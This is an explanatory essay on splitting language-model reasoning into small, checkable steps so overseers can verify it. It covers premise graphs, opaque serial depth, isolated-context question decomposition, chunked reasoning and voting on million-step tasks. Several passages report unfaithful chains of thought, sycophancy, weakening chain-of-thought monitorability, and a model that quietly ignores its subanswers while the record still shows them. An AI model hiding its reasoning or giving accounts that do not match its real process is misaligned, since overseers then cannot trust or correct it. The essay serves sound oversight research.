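# Constraining language model reasoning to bounded, checkable steps

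## What a bounded, checkable reasoning step is

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates them one at a time. At each step, it takes in the text so far, picks a next token, and appends it. All the text it can use at a given step is its context.

On hard questions, current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers developed this practice because it improved the answers, and it happened to give overseers something to read. But a chain of thought can run to thousands of words, and a single error can invalidate it. Some researchers have therefore tried to make each written conclusion rest on a few stated premises, so that a person or another model could judge it without reading everything else. A bounded step is one such conclusion together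 with whatever support the model offers for it.

### The chain as a graph

Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pens at £6 a box, gives away 9 pens and sells the rest at £1 each. What is her profit? A model might write:

1. Ana has 3 × 12 = 36 pens.
2. The boxes cost 3 × £6 = £18.
3. After the gift she has 36 − 9 = 27 pens left.
4. Selling them brings in 27 × £1 = £27.
5. Her profit is £27 − £18 = £9.

The order of the list doesn't show which steps depend on which. If we draw an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it, step 5 receives two arrows, one from step 4 and one from step 2. Step 3 has an arrow to step 4 but none to step 5. The number of arrows into a step is its fan-in.

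Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, give this picture an exact form. A chain becomes a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the arrows never loop back. The premises of a step sᵢ are a set Pᵢ of earlier steps that satisfies two conditions:

- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1
- F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0, for every sⱼ in Pᵢ

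F is 1 when a checker can verify the step from the given set of premises, and 0 otherwise. So the premises must be sufficient, and each one must be necessary. Without step 2, a checker can't confirm the £9 in step 5 from the revenue alone.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a paper on diagnosing errors in chains of thought, counts the question as step 0, which can serve as a premise like any other step. This is convenient, but it lumps several facts together. If each fact counts separately, step 1 has two premises (3 boxes, 12 pens in each), and all five steps have a fan-in of two, as long as the checker supplies the definition of profit.

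The definition depends on F. A checker who can do five sums at once can verify step 5 from the question alone, which makes the question a minimal set of premises. A fan-in of two therefore means little unless the definition also fixes how much work a single check may involve.

### Fan-in, context and unwritten computation

That is one reason a bounded step needs limits on more than its fan-in. The other two limits apply to the context available to the model while it writes the step, and to the computation it does without writing anything down. None of the three limits guarantees the others.

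If a developer requires every step to cite at most two premises, text that a step doesn't cite can still influence it. Suppose step 5 cites only steps 2 and 4. When the model writes step 5, its context still includes the whole question, every earlier step, and anything else in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably £9.

Shortening the context would keep the user's remark out of the step, but it would not limit the fan-in, the number of inputs the step depends on. Forty prices fit in a few lines, and their total depends on all forty. A short context doesn't limit the amount of work in a step either. The pens question takes fewer than thirty words, and a capable model can read it and write "£9" as its only step, doing all five sums where nobody can read them.

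Limiting that hidden work first requires measuring it. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, signals travel up through a stack of layers and can return to the bottom only through a token that the model writes and then reads. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the hidden work by treating the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations and marking certain points in it as readable, which for an ordinary model are its tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest run of operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

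For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the reported upper bound on serial depth is 4370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. The bound is 4,490 at the model's maximum length, and halving the text lowers it by only 8. A strict limit on serial depth would therefore barely restrict how much context or how many premises the model could use. Serial depth also counts only operations that have to wait for one another, so a model can run any number of operations in parallel without adding to it.

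"Readable" also needs a definition. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard based on where the text came from. Pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, must have taught the model to produce human-understandable output at that point in its computation. Since then, developers must not have enlarged the set of possible outputs or altered the model to treat those outputs as another type of data. By this standard, a token still counts as readable even if later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. The standard deliberately allows this so that a developer can work out a model's depth before training it. As a result, a low depth guarantees that the model produces text frequently, but not that the text makes sense.

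### What a check can establish

Now suppose the model makes a mistake in step 1 and writes 32 pens. It then finds 23 pens left, £23 in revenue and a profit of £5. Steps 3, 4 and 5 are all false, but each follows from its premises. A local check, which judges a step from its stated premises alone, would pass all three and fail only step 1.

Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in isolation but rests on a false premise. The graph shows which later steps a mistake affects. Step 2 comes after the mistake, but no arrow connects them, so the £18 is still correct. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that earlier work simply discarded every step after the first mistake, which here would throw out a correct figure.

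Checking a single step shows only whether it follows from its premises. Establishing that the premises are true requires further checks, back to the facts in the question. If every step passes and those facts are true, the conclusion is also true, so a long chain of reasoning can be verified without any one checker having to judge the whole. This works well for arithmetic, but when each inference is only likely, the uncertainty accumulates across steps.

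The steps in a correct chain may not have produced the answer. The user's remark could have led the model to £9 before it wrote anything, and the model could then have written five correct sums that reach £9. The text would be the same either way. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, and checking the sums can't measure it.

A researcher can test faithfulness by changing the cost in step 2 to £20, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer changes to £7. If the answer stays at £9, the model probably wasn't using the written cost. It may also have corrected the false figure without writing the correction, which makes the result harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning, depending on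 the task and the size of the model. Faithful reasoning can still be incorrect, as when a model writes the wrong number of pens, 32, and then uses that number to reach its answer.

### Why overseers want such steps

Overseers already rely on models' written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI system monitors another by reading its actions and the text in which it plans them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

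These monitors currently read whatever the model writes, and that may become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than the team expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to one cause. As models get better at predicting text, they also get better at solving problems without written reasoning.

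This strengthens the case for imposing some structure on the chain of reasoning, rather than relying on models to keep writing informative chains. It also makes that structure harder to impose, because a model that needs fewer written steps can do more reasoning within each one.

Small steps also help the checker. Mukherjee and colleagues note that irrelevant text makes language models worse at mathematical word problems, and they argue that a model checking a step should therefore see only that step's premises.

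For some questions, only the reasoning can be checked. Nobody can wait thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast, for example. In an April 2022 essay, Ought, a non-profit research organisation, compared this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Its engineers had no record of similar telescopes that had worked, so they trusted it because they understood its modules and the plan for its deployment. Ought also argued that an AI system rewarded for results may learn to game the measure of results, whereas a system trained on judgements of its individual steps has no such measure to game. That seems too strong as a general claim, because a system can write a step to impress the judge, although the judge has less to examine at a time.

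### Where the idea came from

The proposal predates the chains of thought it now applies to. In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described an imaginary person who answers questions with the help of copies of himself, each of whom can consult further copies. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method. A human splits a question too hard to answer alone into subquestions, passes each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to imitate the answers that the human and the copies produce together. This makes it a better assistant, so the human can use copies of the improved model to answer harder questions in the next round.

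One test problem asks where an item ends up after many rounds of the same shuffle, σ. The rule σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) splits the problem in half. For 32 rounds, the first question is where the item is after 16, and the second is where 16 more rounds would take it from there. Each question splits the same way until it covers a single round, which anyone can look up.

The method solved this and four other toy problems, at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-coded algorithm replaced the human in every experiment, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. More important here, the finished model learns to give the team's answers by whatever internal route it finds, rather than by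 following the decomposition. The small steps therefore make the training signal checkable, but the model's own reasoning is still opaque.

Ought (2018) considered whether people could solve hard problems by dividing the thinking among workers who each see only a small piece, an approach it called factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and 100 assistants as able as you. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that their replies seem instant to you. Every assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own.

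In the version that Ought presented in talks in spring 2018, each worker gets a workspace with one question in it. The worker can take notes, ask subquestions or reply. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, but they may contain pointers to larger objects, so a worker can ask about a book without pasting it in. With a different person in every workspace and a short time limit, no one can build up an understanding that isn't written down.

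Such a system can in principle run any algorithm, but people working in short bursts may not be able to come up with the right one. Ought's example of a hard case was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader would have spent weeks absorbing the concepts before reaching it. Somebody would have to write those concepts down, and the talk offered only a tentative idea of how.

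By 2022 language models could replace the workers, and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought gave faithfulness as a reason for splitting up the models' reasoning. If the steps do not share the larger context, he argued, the reasoning has to be complete and causally responsible for the conclusion, two properties that an ordinary chain of thought lacks.

In the pens example, suppose a fresh copy of the model receives only the question "What is £27 minus £18?" A user's remark that it never sees cannot sway it, and the subquestion has to contain everything it needs from the earlier steps. Changing the £18 to £20 should therefore change the answer. Anthropic researchers tested this idea experimentally in 2023. However, the argument applies only to the information passed between copies. Each copy still does its own unwritten computation, and the copy that wrote the subquestions saw the whole problem, including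 the remark.

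## Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran the Anthropic experiment. They call their method factored decomposition. One of the worked examples they gave the model asks for the maiden name of the wife of the basketball player with the NBA's all-time scoring record. A model might break that into three subquestions:

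1. Who holds the NBA's all-time scoring record?
2. Who is the wife of [answer 1]?
3. What was the maiden name of [answer 2]?

Subquestion 1 doesn't refer to any other answer, so a fresh copy of the model can answer it immediately in an isolated context. This context contains general instructions, some worked examples and the subquestion, but not the original question or the rest of the list. The answer goes back to the copy that wrote the list, which crosses off subquestion 1 and writes the player's name into subquestion 2. Subquestion 2 now makes sense by itself, so another fresh copy can answer it. The cycle repeats until the copy that wrote the list signals that it has enough information. In a final call, the recomposition, the model receives the original question with every subquestion and subanswer, and produces the final answer.

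Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version in one context, to separate the effect of isolation from the effect of asking subquestions. The model writes a subquestion, answers it, then writes the next. When it answers each subquestion, the context still includes the original question, the answer choices and anything the user said about them.

### The 2023 experiment

The model had the same base model as Claude 1.3, which is now several generations old. It answered 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions.

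| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, isolated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every worked example has the answer A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

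Asking subquestions barely lowered accuracy. Answering them in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 points, but the model still scored above the 79.7% it reached when it saw worked examples and answered without reasoning.

The truncation test cuts off the model's reasoning after each step in turn and prompts it for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer with most of the reasoning missing, the missing part probably didn't matter. The score measures how often these early answers differ from the final one, so a higher score means the model relied on more of its reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate contexts nearly doubled the score, while answering them in one context barely changed it.

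In the second test, another copy of the model inserted a mistake into one step, like changing the cost in the pens example to £20, and the model continued from there. The subquestion format accounted for most of the gain, tripling the rate of changed answers from 9.6% to 28.7%, while isolation added only five points. So which ingredient matters more depends on the test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted chains contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the answer. A model that fully relied on its written reasoning would therefore have changed its answer about twice as often as the model did with the best method.

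Heavier reliance on the written steps may also explain part of the lost accuracy, since a copy of the model given only one subquestion may be unable to detect an absurd earlier answer.

The third test adds a cue that pushes the model toward a wrong answer and is unlikely to appear in its reasoning. In one version, the user says that a wrong answer is probably correct but asks what the model thinks. In the other, the right answer to every worked example is A, and the researchers score only questions with a different right answer. If accuracy falls and the cue never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer.

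Averaged over the two versions, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for chain of thought, 16.0 for subquestions in one context and 3.6 for isolated contexts. Nearly all of the difference comes from the user's suggestion. The run of As hardly affected any of the three methods, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. With the user's suggestion present, subquestions in one context did worse than chain of thought, and worse than worked examples with no reasoning, which lost 16.6 points. The question-and-answer format evidently doesn't protect against the suggestion by itself, and isolated contexts helped because they kept the suggestion out of sight.

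### What isolation guarantees, and where it leaks

Isolation does guarantee one thing exactly. Call the user's remark r, a subquestion s and its answer a. For any given s,

P(a | s, r) = P(a | s)

because r isn't in the context that produced a. The model doesn't have to be honest for this to hold, and it makes no difference how much unwritten computation goes into the answer. A subanswer simply cannot use what its context lacks.

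But r can still affect which subquestions the list-writer asks. Suppose a user asks whether a drug is safe and adds that they are sure it is. A list-writer influenced by the remark might ask only about the drug's benefits. Every subanswer could be correct, and the isolated copies could not detect that the list left out the risks.

The remark can also influence the recomposition, since the model again sees it attached to the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected this, noting that the model could still ignore subanswers that didn't fit its bias. The remaining 9.2-point drop suggests that the remark did have some influence, either at this step or when the model wrote the list of subquestions. The researchers also found cases where the subanswers supported more than one choice. The model sometimes picked the right one without explaining why, so the deciding step never appeared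 in the text.

Isolation also doesn't remove the influence of knowledge stored in the model. In another of their examples, the model has to work out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, and isolated copies supply the dates 1996 and 2004. Those dates come from training, and nothing in either copy's context supports them. If training taught the model a misconception or a prejudice, every fresh copy has it. A local check has no premises to compare the dates against, so somebody has to look them up.

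The opposite problem is that isolation can remove context a subquestion needs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model generate subquestions that were unanswerable without more context. Sometimes it repeated a subquestion without fixing the wording and failed again. This happened even though they had extended their worked examples partly to prevent it.

One result in their appendix shows how easily this failure can be mistaken for a success. They tested sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with prompts in which users describe their own views before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model without this tendency would disagree with the user half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with isolated contexts, against 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers did not count this apparent improvement as evidence of greater faithfulness.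 They concluded that the model had probably failed to pass on enough information for the copies to infer the user's views. The reasoning also discussed those views openly, so their influence wasn't hidden in the first place.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated these faithfulness tests on models from 2025 or 2026. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) still cites the 2023 experiment for question decomposition and concludes that the problem of unfaithful reasoning is only partly solved.

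Repeating the experiment would require a different version of the bias test. The original works only if the reasoning never mentions the cue, which was true of essentially all the samples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues scanned. Newer models often mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the answers that the hint had influenced. An earlier study found 39%, and the newer figure is probably higher partly because of more explicit hints and a looser definition of acknowledgement. An answer that openly defers to the user may be wrong without being unfaithful, so a drop in accuracy can no longer distinguish open deference from unfaithful reasoning.

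*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a replication on accuracy. It tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each require a chain of facts, which the models had to answer from memory. The researchers supplied the subquestions and checked every list by hand, so bad splitting couldn't cause the errors. Each model answered the question directly, then with all the subquestions in one call, then with each subquestion in an isolated call.

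Splitting questions helped the weaker models a lot. On one of the six question sets, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 45.5% to 72.3% with the subquestions in one call and to 68.3% with isolated calls. The gains disappeared for the strongest models. GPT-5.1 did worse with isolated calls than with a direct question on five of the six sets, by as much as 7.8 points. Averaged over the sets, its isolated calls scored 3.9 points below its single call with subquestions, almost exactly the same gap as in 2023. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.7 points lower with isolated calls, though the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost nothing. The single call also included worked examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, isolation seems to lower accuracy even when models are given perfect lists of subquestions. A likely reason is that the original question often clarifies which person or place a subquestion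 refers to.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest using the split answer to check the direct one. When the two disagree, the model should output "I don't know". This method detected wrong answers better than standard measures of model uncertainty. It is useful, but it shows only that an answer is unreliable and doesn't explain where the direct answer came from.

Other recent work uses isolation more narrowly, to hide one biasing detail. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) lets a model consult a fresh copy of itself that hasn't seen the detail, which reduces biases and sycophancy. In one test, the model judges 60 disputes in which the user is a party. Each dispute appears twice, once with the user on each side, and a model that judges only on content should reach the same verdict both times. The calling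 model still writes the question for its copy, so the list-writing leak remains.

Isolated contexts are now common in engineering, mostly for other reasons. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, hands tasks to subagents with their own contexts. This saves space and keeps clutter out of the main conversation. But a subagent can take on a large task, so the steps aren't necessarily small.

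### When splitting a problem pays

The experiments so far split problems only one level deep. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) lets the model split subproblems again. For each problem, the model first decides whether it is small enough to solve directly. If not, it writes a list of subproblems with labels such as P-1 and P-2. A later subproblem can use an earlier result by citing its label, as in "Reverse the list: {P-1}". A scheduler solves the subproblems in the right order, and the model then merges the results into an answer to the parent problem. Subproblems don't include the history of the problems above them, so each must contain all the data needed to solve it.

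Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also worked out when this should beat a direct attempt. Let d be the chance that the model splits a problem correctly, m the chance that it merges the results correctly, and a₁ to a_w its accuracy on the w subproblems. Then the overall accuracy is

d × m × a₁ × a₂ × … × a_w

If a model splits a problem correctly 98% of the time, merges the answers correctly 98% of the time, and solves each of four subproblems 95% of the time, it gets the whole problem right 78% of the time. Splitting therefore helps only if a direct attempt would succeed less than 78% of the time. In general, splitting helps only if splitting and merging together are easier than solving the problem directly, and each subproblem is easier too.

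Experiments on Llama 3 70B show the crossover. In one task, the model had to take a given letter from each word in a list and join the letters. With worked examples of the same task, a direct attempt was at least as good as recursive splitting on lists of up to 20 words, but splitting was better at 50 words. With only general examples, the crossover came between 10 and 20 words. On a second task, replacing words by their lengths and reversing the list, it came between five and seven words. To even out the computation, the direct methods got several attempts and a vote. Both tasks suit splitting very well, because a list of words is easy to divide into shorter lists. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that many problems are not so easy to divide, especially in the natural sciences. The formula also suggests that GPT-5.1 gained so little from splitting because its direct attempts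 were already good.

When the model got the syntax of a reference wrong, the program sent out a subproblem with its data missing, such as "Reverse the following list:" followed by nothing. The researchers had told the model that it could fix mistakes while merging the subanswers. Because it has the parent problem in its context at that point, it often detected the error, ignored the subproblems and tried to solve the whole problem directly. This helps accuracy, so the product formula can underestimate how often the model succeeds. But it is a problem for oversight, because the answer no longer depends on the subanswers even though the record still shows a tree of them. A developer who wants the tree to explain the answer would have to forbid the repair and accept more wrong answers.

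### Programming in relay

Before language models could answer subquestions in separate contexts, Ought tried the approach with people. Its progress update (Ought, 2018) described two tools. Mosaic required people to follow the tree of questions and answers that Ought had proposed in its talks. Relay let people divide a problem however they liked, so that Ought could see what strategies they came up with.

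*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes the Relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need some insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with the problem, the shared notes and the code so far, then passed everything to someone who hadn't seen the problem before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay teams spent 48 hours on 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and solved four.

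The longest chain had 41 players. They made real progress, but one wrong line of code was never fixed because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. A player who took part in several chains recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. Chains went best when an earlier player had left a task that made sense by itself. On one problem about primes, for example, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which anyone could do without understanding the rest.

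Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion. The players were new to the game, 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, and there was no proper comparison with people working alone. Relay players also saw the whole problem, unlike the copies in factored decomposition. Their limits were time and the difficulty of passing on their understanding in notes.

### Whether insight can be divided

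Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, had argued earlier in 2018 that this difficulty is fundamental. He was criticising Christiano's proposal to build a capable system out of many copies of an agent that each work for a short time. He imagined copies that start the day knowing only arithmetic, are bright enough to grasp algebra by evening, and then stop. He asked how a system of them would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks.

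Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it is hard to explain in everyday terms. A person can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no comparable picture that would let someone without calculus use the technique in a design, let alone invent it. The copies could perhaps make the discovery collectively by following written rules, but they would then be like clerks operating a machine whose purpose none of them knows. If no clerk understands the technique, none can tell whether the system is using it for good or ill, so their honesty doesn't help. Yudkowsky's general point was that a system can be untrustworthy even when all its parts are trustworthy.

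Christiano accepted that last point but said that his argument didn't depend on it. He thought that specific optimisation pressures make systems harmful. He planned to start with weak agents free of those pressures, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing the pressures. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together.

Christiano agreed that dividing the work can't yield better insights than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that even people with little time each would eventually reach good enough answers. He saw the dispute as one about how far thinking can be divided, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Relay wasn't such a test, because although Yudkowsky would have predicted its outcome, Christiano's side never expected much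 from small groups of people either. They were counting on far larger trees, with machines doing most of the work.

*AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 AI safety class in Paris, raises the further doubt that some tasks are serial, so extra workers can't speed them up beyond a point. This limits speed more than it limits division of the work, because workers can take serial steps one after another. The summary also cites the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a large online team of amateurs guided by strong players. This suggests that many weaker minds don't easily combine to match a great one. However, everyone on the team could see the whole board, so the match is weak evidence about isolated contexts. As a counterexample, the summary notes that people reached the Moon, which no individual could have done. But many of the engineers involved had years to master their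 part, rather than fifteen minutes.

According to the same summary, dividing up work might still help to verify it even if it fails as a way to produce it. Verification matters more for checkable reasoning, because a model that already has the insight only needs to set out its argument in pieces that others can judge.

Ought (2020) tested this easier task with people. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. Whether the claim was true or false, the expert then supported it with subclaims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely its claim was, given the support. The procedure accepted the top claim only if every step passed.

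Judges who saw the bare claim did no better than chance. With the two-level arguments, and with cut-offs that Ought chose afterwards to avoid false acceptances, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. This result is encouraging but fragile, because judges disagreed widely about the same step. With another reasonable pair of cut-offs, the procedure accepted 12 true claims and 9 false ones. In eight of those nine, the judges failed to notice that part of a claim had no support.

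One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called them "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, partly because one of the group had finished college. But the evidence was spread across the review, and the second expert couldn't find a short quotation that included all of it. True claims could be hard to support for the same reason. A review might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quotation from it would persuade a judge. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases, but its experiment used only two levels.

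## Passing only a short state from step to step

Relay's programmers passed on their work in shared notes, and one of them spent a whole turn reading ten pages. Long chains of thought create a similar problem for language models. A model that has written 50,000 tokens of reasoning attends to all of them for every token it adds. An overseer who wants to know what the next step depends on has to consider all of them too.

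One remedy is to clear the context regularly and carry forward only a short state. The next piece of reasoning can then depend only on that state, the question and the model's training. Mathematicians call a process Markovian if its future depends only on its present state. Researchers have tried this on long mathematical reasoning and on a puzzle that takes more than a million moves.

### Reasoning in chunks

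The method called Delethink comes from Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*. In their main experiment it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to about 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the program deletes everything except the last 4,000 tokens. It also keeps the first 100 tokens of the first chunk, which may contain a plan.
3. In a fresh context, the model reads the question, those 100 tokens and the carried state, then writes up to 4,000 more tokens.
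4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or has used five chunks, which allows 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning.

The carried state is the last text the model wrote, not a summary, and it may start in the middle of a calculation. An older result carries over only if the model has restated it recently.

The researchers taught the model to do this with reinforcement learning, which makes the choices in a model's successful attempts more likely. They started with R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, and about 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. In each of 1,000 rounds, the model made eight attempts at each of 128 problems. An attempt scored 1 if it reached the right answer within the token limit and 0 otherwise, and that score applied to every chunk in the attempt. Training therefore encourages the model to restate results that later chunks need. But the score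 doesn't depend on whether a person could follow the carried state.

Delethink's main purpose was to save computation. A transformer compares each token it writes with every earlier token in the context. Writing N tokens in one context takes 1 + 2 + … + N comparisons, or about N²/2, so doubling the length of the reasoning quadruples the number of comparisons. Delethink limits the comparisons for each token to about 8,000 earlier tokens, plus the question. Doubling the length then doubles the number of chunks, and so only doubles the number of comparisons.

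Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that a chunk of n tokens requires computation roughly proportional to n². Reasoning S times as long requires about n²S² in one context, but about 2n²S with Delethink, which needs about 2S chunks because half of each chunk is carried text. The model also has to process the carried text twice, so Delethink uses slightly more computation overall until the reasoning reaches about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it uses 17 times less. For training runs in which the reasoning averages 96,000 tokens, the researchers estimate that one H100, a high-end AI chip, would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 months with ordinary reasoning.

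### What the model lost and kept

Deleting most of the reasoning did little harm. On three sets of competition problems, the model trained with Delethink scored higher than one trained to reason for 24,000 tokens in a single context. On doctoral-level science questions and programming, which neither model had trained on, the Delethink model matched or slightly beat the other. A model trained to reason for only 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than the Delethink model, so the later chunks helped raise the score.

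The difference grew when the researchers let the models reason for longer than they had in training. The ordinary model stopped improving near its training limit, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It solved some problems only after reasoning for as many as 140,000 tokens. With 150 more rounds of training and a limit of 96,000 tokens, the model reached 49% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

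It is less clear how much the training taught the model about writing a good carried state. R1-Distill 1.5B could already do most of this before any training with Delethink, and so could much larger models. By majority vote over its attempts, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 of the science questions with chunks and 159 without. Shrinking the carried state from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to the R1-Distill models, as long as the chunks stayed at 8,000 tokens. These models apparently tend to restate the information they need or work it out again. Aghajohari and colleagues speculate that this tendency comes from human writing, where people tend to state explicitly the results they use later.

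The bounded state hurt performance in some cases. To try to break the method, the researchers chose crosswords, where a solver has to remember every word already in the grid. On 7×7 puzzles, chunked reasoning did about as well as ordinary reasoning, but on 14×14 puzzles it did worse. These tests used models without Delethink training, so they don't show whether training would close the gap. Chunks of 2,000 tokens also worked badly. The R1-Distill models hardly ever finished within the limit, and a model trained with such chunks performed worse than the others throughout. Qwen3, a model built for much longer contexts, did better on long problems with a larger carried state.

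The last few thousand tokens may not be the best state to pass on. In *Reasoning Cache* (2026), the paper's method of reasoning in repeated rounds outperformed an untrained version of Delethink at every token budget. The paper suggests two reasons why Delethink levels off: the model stops once it has given an answer, and a context that opens in the middle of an old argument is unlike anything the model saw in training. The comparison did not include a model trained with Delethink, for which the second reason might matter less.

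Aghajohari and colleagues concede that their method could never work for tasks such as searching a long document, where the answer may depend on any part of the text. In mathematics, a proved lemma can replace its proof, but someone solving a crossword has to keep every filled square, because each one constrains the squares around it.

### A million moves, one call at a time

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks.

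Language models that wrote out the whole solution at once did well with up to five or six disks but failed with more. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later studied a ten-disk version in which the prompt supplied an explicit algorithm. The failures were consistent with small random errors accumulating, rather than a collapse of reasoning. If the errors are random, generating each move a few times should catch them.

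This is what Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did with a system called MAKER. Every move gets its own model calls, each in a fresh context that contains:

- the rules of the puzzle and a small example,
- the previous move,
- the current position of all 20 disks, and
- a procedure for choosing the next move.

If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It replies with its move and the resulting position, which becomes the state for the next call.

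MAKER counts a reply only if it has the right format, its position contains each of the 20 disks exactly once, and it stays under 750 tokens. The length limit is there because longer replies were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model treated a disk as free to move when the smallest disk was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted replies because formatting mistakes often came with reasoning mistakes.

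MAKER counts each remaining reply as a vote and keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then accepts it. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce a long chain of thought before answering, and k = 3, it made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose a call is right with probability p, calls err independently, and there is only one possible wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it has b wrong votes, it has b + k right ones, so its probability is

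pᵇ⁺ᵏ (1 − p)ᵇ

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is

pᵇ (1 − p)ᵇ⁺ᵏ

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever b is. Every winning sequence has one such mirror image, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win the vote as the wrong one. One of them eventually wins, which means the two chances add up to 1. The chance that the step succeeds is therefore

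1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Meyerson and colleagues derive the same formula from the gambler's ruin, a problem about two players who bet until one runs out of money. They treat the case where all wrong votes go to the same answer as the worst case, because several different wrong answers would split those votes.

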